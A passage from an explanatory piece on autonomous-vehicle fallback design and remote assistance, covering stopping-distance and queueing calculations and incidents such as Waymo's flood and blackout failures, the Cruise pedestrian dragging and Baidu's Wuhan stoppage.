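A car can combine these, for instance by slowing down while asking for help. Pulling over and stopping in the lane both lead to a minimal risk condition, the stopped state that a fallback aims for. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues describe three emergency manoeuvres in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*. The car can stop in its lane, or it can move to the emergency lane and either stop there or drive slowly to the nearest garage.

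Stopping in the lane disrupts traffic the most but relies the least on perception. To pull over, the car has to detect the kerb and any obstacles and determine its own position. A car that has lost most of its perception may therefore only be able to stop in its lane.

To widen its margin behind another vehicle, the car can recalculate its following distance. Forrai and colleagues use a worst-case formula, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes gently:

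d = d_min + v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, *T* the reaction time, *a* the car's acceleration during that time, *b* the car's braking, *B* the braking of the vehicle ahead, and d_min the required final gap. If both vehicles are travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with *T* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s², *B* = 8 m/s² and d_min = 2 metres, the car should stay about 25 metres back. If rain reduces the braking it can count on to 3 m/s², the distance grows to about 35 metres.

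### A time budget

At 65 mph, a car covers 29.1 metres per second. With half a second of delay and braking at 4 m/s², it needs

29.1 × 0.5 + 29.1²/(2 × 4) ≈ 14.5 + 105.5 = 120 metres

and nearly eight seconds to stop. Under the same assumptions, a car that recognises hazards only 50 metres ahead should drive no faster than about 40 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² would shorten the stop from 65 mph to about 75 metres, but it would also give the driver behind less time to react.

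Half a second is a tight allowance. Forrai and colleagues sent a vehicle a varying series of acceleration commands and measured its response. It took 0.3 seconds to begin responding, and its acceleration then approached the requested value with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, meaning that it had made about 63 percent of the change after a further 0.2 seconds. In braking, the delay and gradual build-up would together add almost as much distance as half a second with no braking. A car with the same response at 65 mph would use up the whole allowance, leaving no time to recognise the hazard or choose what to do. If those steps took another half second, the stopping distance would be about 135 metres. The researchers built their model for urban speeds of up to 50 km/h, and other cars may respond faster, so developers have to measure this delay for each vehicle.

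The time budget also limits the available responses. If a remote assistant takes 20 seconds to answer, a car travelling at a constant 65 mph covers 580 metres before the answer arrives. For most hazards, the car therefore has to slow down or stop before human advice can help.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The software that drives well in ordinary traffic is usually too complicated to prove safe. One way to deal with this, which Forrai and colleagues call runtime assurance, is to let that software drive but pair it with a much simpler backup controller. A monitor checks the car's state and the main controller's commands, and if they would break a safety condition, the backup takes over and carries out an emergency manoeuvre.

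The backup only has to perform a few manoeuvres, so engineers can verify it more quickly and cheaply than the main controller. They can also change the main controller without certifying the backup again, which is useful for developers who update the driving software often.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry 30 metres away, and the design requires a gap of at least 5 metres. The current gap meets that requirement, but if the backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs about 39 metres to stop, so braking alone can no longer prevent a collision. To preserve the 5-metre gap, the backup should have taken over when the lorry was still more than 44 metres away.

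Forrai and colleagues define a safe state with this in mind. Let *A* be the set of states that satisfy the safety condition now, and let φ(x, t) be the state the car reaches if it starts in state *x* and the backup controls it for time *t*. The safe set is

S = {x : φ(x, t) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

The monitor lets the main controller continue only while the car will remain in *S*. To check this, software can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the car's predicted position and see whether it ever breaks the safety condition. The safe set depends on both the car and its backup, so a backup that brakes harder has a larger safe set and can take over later.

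A backup also has to be reliable, and so does the equipment that switches to it. In one of the designs that Forrai and colleagues analyse, diagnostics identify a faulty channel and disconnect it. Let *p* be the probability that each of two channels fails during some period, and *c* the probability that the diagnostics deal with a fault correctly. If the channels fail independently and the switch itself never fails, their formula gives

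P(system fails) = p² + 2(1 − c)·p(1 − p)

If *p* is 1 in 100 and the diagnostics are perfect, the system fails once in 10,000 periods. If the diagnostics miss one fault in ten, it fails about 21 times as often. Nearly all of those failures come from missed faults, so a better backup would hardly help.

This calculation applies to hardware faults. California's disengagement records suggest that cars detect their own perception errors less readily than hardware faults, so *c* is probably lower for misread scenes.

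Forrai and colleagues give the backup its own sensors, of different types from the main system's, so the two are less likely to make the same perception errors. If the diagnostics detect a fault in the backup, they signal the main controller to carry out the emergency manoeuvre.

### Always keeping a safe path available

A planner can apply the same idea before any alarm sounds. In fallback-safe planning, the software calculates in every cycle both an intended path and a fallback that branches off from it and ends with the car stopped somewhere safe. The car commits to the next short stretch of the intended path only if it will still have a safe fallback at the end of that stretch. Otherwise it follows the fallback approved in the previous cycle. A car that starts with a safe fallback will always have one, as long as the planner's assumptions hold.

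A car approaching a flooded dip at 40 mph needs 49 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². Its planner decides every half second, during which the car covers 9 metres. When the water is 60 metres away, driving on for one more cycle leaves 51 metres, which is enough to stop. A second cycle would leave only 42 metres, so the planner brakes after the first, and the car stops about 2 metres from the water.

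If ice reduces braking to 2 m/s², however, the car needs 89 metres to stop and ends up in the dip, even though every step passed the planner's checks. The guarantee fails because the road no longer matches the braking model, as can happen in irregular operation. Planners can use cautious assumptions about grip and what other road users might do, but a planner that allows for every swerve by every neighbouring car may never find a gap large enough to join a busy road.

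The fallback also needs to end in a sensible place, not on a level crossing or at the entrance to a fire station. The map can mark places to avoid in advance, but not temporary ones, such as a lane that ambulances are using to reach a crash.

### How sure does the car need to be?

Most alarms about rare conditions will be false, even with a good detector, so the car can't treat each one as an emergency. A reasonable rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm:

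expected harm of an action = P · (harm if the alarm is right) + (1 − P) · (harm if it is wrong)

where *P* is the probability that the alarm is right. The table applies the rule to a warning of deep water ahead. The harm values are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Action | Harm if deep | Harm if shallow | Expected, *P* = 0.05% | Expected, *P* = 0.5% | Expected, *P* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
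| Keep speed | 2,000 | 0 | **1.0** | 10.0 | 400.0 |
| Slow down and drive through | 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 | **6.0** | 200.8 |
| Stop in lane | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | **10.0** is beaten by slowing | **10.0** |

Keeping speed causes the least harm when the alarm has a 0.05 percent chance of being right, slowing down when the chance is 0.5 percent, and stopping when it is 20 percent. With these values, the car should stop when the chance of deep water exceeds about 0.9 percent. On a freeway, where stopping might cause ten times as much harm, the threshold would rise to about 10 percent. If the car can turn into a side street, with a harm of 3, it should turn once the chance exceeds 0.2 percent.

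The same alarm can call for different responses in different weather. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of deep floods and wrongly flags 5 percent of other wet patches as deep floods. If 1 wet patch in 10,000 is a deep flood, an alarm has about a 0.2 percent chance of being right, and the car should slow down. During a storm in which 1 wet patch in 20 is a deep flood, the chance rises to 50 percent, and the car should stop.

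The rule depends on harm values that nobody can measure precisely. Blocked lanes are hard to weigh against a drowned passenger, and the operator's data may not include the harm a stopped car does by delaying an ambulance. Writing the values down at least lets other engineers question them.

A car can often delay the choice by slowing down. At 5 m/s it can stop in less than 6 metres, so it can approach the water, observe it from closer up and still halt at the edge. This helps only if the car then stops when the water still looks too deep.

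### The San Antonio flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to recall report 26E026, which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" instead of stopping. SFist reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

Waymo describes a general defect in which a car on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. It left the field for the cause blank, and the report doesn't give the car's speed, its distance from the water when it detected the flood, or its estimate of the depth. The designers may have considered stopping on a fast road more dangerous than driving slowly through water that was probably shallow. That would be defensible for most puddles, but there needs to be a point at which the car stops.

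The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 systems on vehicles capable of driverless operation. The controls and map changes are an interim remedy that reduces how often the cars encounter floods but does not change how they respond to them.

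Choosing a safe response also depends on knowing where floods are likely. In May, another empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in Atlanta and stood there for about an hour, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo said the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, which are among the signals the company uses to prepare its fleet.

In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing it. Neither the remedy nor the amended report appears to be public as of late November 2026, although Waymo's report on a separate freeway recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), describes specific software changes.

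When Waymo resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September, CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported software updates that improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and adjust their navigation. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also mentions flood detection among the updates. Neither report identifies these updates as the recall's final remedy. Better detection could help a car judge depth, but the car in the April incident had already detected the danger, so the change in navigation addresses the reported defect more directly.

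### Stopping for water that others can cross

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake. In early May 2026, one blocked traffic on North Lamar in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. SFist mentions earlier cases of cars stopping in traffic for small puddles and speculates that the behaviour behind the recall was an overcorrection for them.

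San Francisco had more of these stoppages on November 18. One car stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes the San Francisco Chronicle's report that other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car disabled at a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

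These reports come mostly from witnesses and videos, so they don't show how often the cars stop unnecessarily. Some of the stops may also have been right. Water rose as high as three feet in parts of San Francisco that day, and driving through it may have been unsafe even if some human drivers got through.

If Waymo only moved the threshold for stopping, it would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. Reducing both requires better evidence about the water's depth. The car could compare the waterline with the height of a kerb, use a detailed map of the road's elevation, or watch how far the water rises on the wheels of vehicles ahead. If the car does decide to stop, it could wait in a side street to leave the passable lane open.

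The operator can pause service before any car has to respond to dangerous conditions. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, ahead of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing prevents both mistakes, but it leaves passengers without a ride and works only for conditions that can be forecast.

### The Cruise collision

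On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then the self-driving unit of General Motors, carried out a fallback that made a crash much worse. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) notes that the published version of Exponent's 86-page analysis contains redactions.

In San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which was one car length behind in the next lane. According to Exponent's findings, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the robotaxi's sensors detected that first collision, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. She then dropped out of view of its lidar object detection, and its left wheel ran over her before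 it stopped.

The car then started moving again. Its software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb instead of staying where it was. Fox Business reports that it dragged the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that led the car to continue driving. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so if it had located itself correctly, it would have had little reason to pull over, even after a side collision.

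Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor side impact, since a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. However, it requires near certainty that nobody is under or in front of the car. As an illustration with invented values, suppose staying put has a harm of 1, and pulling over has a harm of 0.1 if nobody is there and 1,000 if somebody is. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is there is below about 1 in 1,100. If the car is already beside the kerb, pulling over has almost no benefit, so the car should stay still even when the chance is smaller than that.

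A minimal risk condition can therefore be relied on to minimize risk only if the car's assessment of its situation is correct. The Cruise car followed a plausible procedure for a side collision with nobody underneath, but it had not been in a side collision and a person was underneath it. A verified backup controller would not have helped if it had relied on the same assessment of the crash. A remote assistant would probably not have helped either, because the movement was so short.

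Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the collision detection subsystem could make a car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", including after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path.

After a collision, a check could keep the car still while anyone it was tracking just before the impact is unaccounted for. Keeping every car still after any contact would be simpler, but it would leave cars in live traffic after a scraped mirror. The Cruise car had the information needed for the narrower check. Exponent found that it had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before hitting her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Her disappearance from the lidar data should have counted as a reason to stay still.

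## Remote assistance when many cars need help at once

A car that has stopped safely may still need a person to tell it how to continue. On an ordinary day, a few remote assistants can serve a large fleet because only a few cars need help at any moment, but a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help with the same problem within minutes.

### From the car's question to the human's answer

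In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, was among those that replied, as were Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox. Waymo's letter describes a request roughly as follows:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It stays in control of its driving, and it may ask even when it could safely continue by itself.
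2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the answer with what its sensors now show, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a shared pool, and the next request may come from any car.

Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before an agent answers.

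Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and a separate American team handles collisions and contact with the police. One agent can cover 43 cars if requests are rare. For example, if each car sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds (invented figures), 43 cars would keep an agent busy for about 21 minutes of the hour. The real rate is unknown outside the companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' replies to its questions, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

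The same report treats transmission delay as a serious danger and cites research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving unsafe. Waymo's median delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Delay matters less for advice than for steering, because the car avoids collisions by itself. Even the half-second round trip to centres abroad is short compared with the time a person needs to understand a junction, and the wait for a free agent can be far longer than either.

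If a Waymo car cannot keep a stable connection, it should look for a safe place to pull over, and if one assistance centre goes down, the others take over its work. Aurora states a broader requirement that its trucks remain safe if an assistant does not respond "for whatever reason", for instance by pulling off the freeway. This includes times when the connection works but every agent is busy. When that happened in San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited where they were.

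In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may fit Level 3 better than Level 4. The objection has some force, because a Level 4 car is supposed to complete its fallback without human help, and J3016 does not specify how bad a stopping place can be before the stop no longer counts as a completed fallback.

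### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

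According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars detected some dark signals as early as noon and crossed those junctions for several hours without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, power cuts at its own facilities led Waymo to start calling cars back. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent reached them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sped up parking cars or returning them to depots.

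Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stoppages, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars had already parked out of traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two.

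Waymo's figure counts stops, an average of about two per car, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that not all the stops involved dark signals. Congestion, erratic driving by others or an ordinary wait behind a stationary vehicle could also keep a car stopped for two minutes. The company says that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed help.

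Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the 1,593 stops by that number would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops happened elsewhere, and a car that waited ten minutes before crossing may still count as a success. The length of the stops would be more informative. Each lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, and the true total could be many times that. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

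### Blocked emergency vehicles

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, on behalf of its fire, police and emergency departments as well. Fire dispatch records identify three incidents:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
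- An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, dispatchers sent firefighters to a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53.

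The first of these happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain it.

The blackout also overloaded the hotline that dispatchers used to get cars moved. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes.

City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked transit vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending rides stops new trips, but a car on its way to a depot still has to get through the dark junctions. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, its incident manager said at the March hearing.

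The city warns that these records are incomplete because its staff put emergency work ahead of documenting robotaxis, and that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The three dispatch records are stronger evidence than the 42 reports because they give times and locations, but traffic that was already bad might have caused some of the ambulance's delay.

### A queue of cars

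A simple model with invented numbers shows how remote assistance with plenty of spare capacity can become overloaded. It has 300 cars and 20 agents, and an agent needs one minute for each answer.

Suppose each car asks for help once an hour on a normal day. The agents then receive about five requests a minute, which keeps five of the 20 busy. If the cars ask independently, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about two, so all 20 will almost never be busy at once.

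Now the power fails, and each car reaches a dark signal after every 3 minutes of driving. If it asks for help at every signal, the agents can't keep up. Engineers call this a finite-population queue, because a car that is already waiting cannot send another request, which limits how long the queue can get. Let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of agents, *S* the minutes per answer, *Z* the driving time between requests and *W* the wait for an agent. Each car repeats a cycle that lasts Z + W + S minutes. While every agent is busy, they complete c/S requests a minute, so

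N = (c/S) · (Z + W + S)

and therefore

W = N·S/c − Z − S = 300 × 1/20 − 3 − 1 = 11 minutes.

At 20 answers a minute, an 11-minute wait means 220 cars are waiting. Another 20 are with an agent, and only 60 are driving.

| How often a car asks | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| At every signal | 11 minutes | 220 |
| At one signal in two | 8 minutes | 160 |
| At one signal in four | 2 minutes | 40 |
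| At one signal in five | About 16 seconds | About 5 |

In the last row, a car drives for 15 minutes between requests, so demand is at most 300/16, or about 19 requests a minute, just below the 20 the agents can answer. The 16-second wait assumes that driving and answering times are exponentially distributed. If the cars become slightly less confident and ask for help at one signal in four, the wait rises from seconds to minutes. If they still ask at one signal in five but another 100 cars enter the area, the wait rises to 4 minutes. A system like this could handle several small outages with little sign that a larger one would overwhelm it.

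If every signal failed at once and every car asked for help at each one it reached, about 175 cars would be in the queue after five minutes.

The model leaves out cars that resolve their own questions while they wait, which shortens the queue. It also leaves out cars that cannot move even after they get an answer, because another robotaxi is in front of them. Smith noticed such cars in pictures of the blackout and suspected that companies manage the order of requests badly. In the model, one of the 20 agents becomes free every 3 seconds on average, so a car blocking a fire engine would wait only a few seconds if software could identify it and put it first, compared with 11 minutes in order of arrival.

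Serving every request in the model without a lasting queue would take at least 75 agents, about 15 times as many as are busy on a normal day. Remote assistance staffed for independent requests fails when one cause makes many cars request help at once, much as redundant sensors fail together in a common-cause failure.

### More warning, fewer questions

Waymo reports that it now has internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. An alert helps only if the operator can then add agents, remove cars or reduce the number of requests, and in the model it would have a few minutes to do so. In San Francisco, the cars had been seeing dark signals for about five hours before the surge, so counting the dark signals they saw could have given an earlier warning than counting their requests for help.

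Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and says it will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the model, 20 agents can serve only 80 cars that request help at every signal, so the operator would have to take 220 cars off the road. This would be easier to do before the cars had to cross junctions with unlit signals to reach parking.

Waymo's second change eliminates many requests for remote assistance by letting the company mark a region as blacked out and tell the whole fleet. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights.

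Asking a human to confirm that a traffic signal is dark is more useful on a normal day than during a widespread power outage. Suppose that on a normal day 1 signal in 10,000 has no power, and that a car's cameras mistake 1 lit signal in 10,000 for a dark one. A signal that looks dark then has only a 50 percent chance of being dark, so a second opinion is valuable. In an area where 90 percent of signals have no power, the chance is above 99.99 percent, and a second opinion would add almost nothing.

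But the mark has to be accurate and up to date. If one signal in the region still works, or power has just returned, a car that mistakes a red light for a dark one would treat it as a four-way stop, and no human would check. The message also has to reach the car. If the blackout took down the mobile network too, cars without the message might go back to sending requests that nobody could receive.

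### The risk that fewer confirmations add

Waymo describes a confirmation as a check that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed". Knowing that the light is dark because of a blackout is not enough to decide this, because a police officer may be directing traffic, or drivers on the wider road may not be stopping at all.

In an example with invented rates, cars make 7,000 crossings and would start when they should wait in 1 of every 1,000. An agent who checks catches 80 percent of these mistakes. Without confirmations there are 7 wrong starts, and with a confirmation at every signal there are about 1.4. If the cars request confirmation only at the 20 percent of signals where their confidence is lowest, and five of the seven mistakes occur there, about 3 wrong starts remain. In the queue model, this policy also cuts the wait from 11 minutes to seconds.

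Selective confirmation looks like the best of the three, but it works only if the car requests confirmation when it is likely to be wrong. Perception models are often confident when they are wrong, so the mistakes may be concentrated at junctions where the car would not request it. Not every wrong start leads to a crash, because the car continues to monitor cross traffic and can brake. Waymo could show how much protection confirmation provides by publishing how often agents answered "no" to a request, and how often they were right.

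Human answers can also be wrong. According to the senator's report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was able to reject bad advice, but this did not prevent the error. Remote assistants facing a queue of 220 cars may check less carefully, so confirmations could give less protection in a blackout anyway than when few cars need help.

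### Who can move a stopped car

When a car blocks a San Francisco fire crew, firefighters first try hand signals. If those fail, they try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. An employee may be able to reposition the car remotely. If not, the company can release control so a firefighter can move it.

During the blackout, first responders were slowed by the time it took to reach Waymo. California law required operators to provide, by July 1, 2026, a hotline on which a person answers first responders within 30 seconds. SFCTA reports that Waymo has increased training for its hotline staff and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. Letting authorised responders take control of a car without waiting for Waymo to release it would remove the need to call. This would require a secure way to identify responders and training so that they do not move a car while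 a passenger is getting out.

Such authority is most useful for the few cars that block an ambulance or a fire engine, and is not a practical way to clear a whole fleet. If moving one car took five minutes, moving the 220 in the model would take 18 hours of work, when firefighters are unusually busy. San Francisco's fire department received 58 percent more calls than average in the 24 hours from the morning of the blackout. The city and Waymo agree that first responders already do too much of this. Waymo counted two cars that first responders moved, while the city counted at least four such incidents.

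Moving cars remotely could spare responders some of that work, but the companies restrict it. Waymo's tool lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Tesla lets remote operators drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Both methods need a working connection and a free operator, and both may be scarce in a citywide emergency.

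It is better if the car never reaches the scene. San Francisco sends "avoid the area" messages to the companies during emergencies, and its fire and emergency departments want these to go directly into Waymo's software. Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the March hearing. Direct delivery might have helped at the Grant Avenue fire, where the city sent its first message at 5:32 pm, 11 minutes before dispatchers called about the car blocking the street, although nobody has published when that car got there.

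### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China, police confirmed. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, and police reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters story. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway.

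One of the two explanations in circulation is that the cars lost their connection. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the reason, and that a professor at Tongji University thought a communication breakdown was the likely cause. In July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped in place as a fallback, but it named no source.

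The second explanation is that Baidu engineers ordered moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, attributes this finding to a preliminary investigation. This account is more specific and refers to an inquiry, but it is second-hand. The final report was due by the end of May. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or its corrections, although some cars had returned to Wuhan's outlying districts in August. The cause of this well-established stoppage therefore remains uncertain.

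Under either explanation, the shared cause in Wuhan was in the link between the cars and their operator or in what the operator sent over that link. In San Francisco, the cause was outside the company, and most of the stopped cars could drive on once they had an answer or the road had cleared. No account of Wuhan describes a surge of questions from the cars, so more agents or fewer confirmations would probably not have prevented the incident there.

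If the connection failed, the cars needed a fallback that could take them out of the traffic lane without outside help. A draft mandatory Chinese standard described by ifeng would require cars to handle unstable communications with their own onboard systems. If engineers sent a stop command, this fallback would not have been enough, because the connection was working. Baidu would instead need to limit the commands themselves, for example by testing new ones on a few parked cars first and preventing moving cars from stopping in a fast lane just to record data.

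After the cars stopped, passengers in Wuhan also needed help at once. One passenger, whom FintecDaily quotes from another outlet, saw a message promising staff in about five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the emergency button and reached a person within seconds. That passenger opened the door and left. Others spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and ifeng reports that neither the emergency button nor the phone on the rear screen got them effective help. Traffic police eventually brought them down.

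## Correcting failures found on the road

After clearing a stopped or crashed car from the road, the operator has to find out why it failed and change its cars so that they don't fail the same way again. Waymo's recall filings describe several such repairs in some detail. In two cases, involving closed freeway lanes and stopped school buses, its cars kept making similar mistakes after an update meant to prevent them.

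### The repair cycle

Correcting a failure starts with detecting it. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week produces far more recordings than people can watch, so Waymo uses a learned system called the Critic to review driving on the road and in simulation for unsafe behaviour, traffic violations and lesser faults such as uncomfortable braking. Engineers then concentrate on the most complex cases. Riders and local communities also report problems.

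Like the software that searches logs for rare scenes, an automated reviewer that relies on perception's labels can miss a failure, for example when perception has labelled a closed lane as open. Waymo doesn't explain how much the Critic depends on the driving system's labels. Police reports, complaints and the highway department's closure schedules provide a check that doesn't depend on those labels.

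Engineers next search the logs for similar events, including those the car handled well. They need both the failures and the successes to calculate a failure rate, because ten incursions in 50 closures is a very different problem from ten in 5,000. Comparing the two groups can also suggest a cause. If the cars failed only where the cones stood far apart, for example, engineers would first investigate the spacing.

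Meanwhile the operator can restrict where the cars drive, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. This protects people before anyone understands the cause, but the restriction has to cover every variant of the problem, and that is hard to judge early on.

Developers can correct a failure by changing the map, the planning software or a trained network. A map update can route cars around a planned closure the same day, but it doesn't help with a lane that a crew closes without notice. Retraining can help with both kinds of closure. Waymo extracts relevant recordings, labels them automatically and trains its models on them. Because failures are scarce, developers often have to repeat the examples in the training data or add simulated variations. If they overdo this, the network may start to detect closures on open roads.

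Engineers therefore have to test for new errors as well as the old one. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 freeway closures a week, and an update cuts incursions from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. That prevents nine incursions a week. If the update also causes needless braking in 1 of every 100,000 lane changes, and the fleet makes 2 million lane changes a week, it adds 20 cases of needless braking. Tests at closures alone would show only the improvement. (These numbers are invented.)

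Waymo validates a retrained model in simulation and then puts it through a safety review that includes expert judgement. It usually releases the new software to part of the fleet at a time and monitors the results. A staged release catches common errors better than rare ones. In this example, an update that fixed nothing would leave the cars still entering 1 closure in 100. If the first cars to receive it met 50 closures in a week, they would have about a 61 percent chance of entering none of them.

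### Freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's amended NHTSA filing for its first freeway recall, 26E035, lists one event on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Its Field Safety Committee started reviewing the events on April 20. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

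On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 systems capable of driverless freeway operation.

Waymo attributes the May events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. In its filing, Waymo does not specify which of these failures occurred in each of the seven cars.

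When Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA on June 17, it promised software improvements without describing them in detail. It described them in an amended filing on July 2. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in that situation. Waymo changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. The update started on June 16 and had reached every car by June 29.

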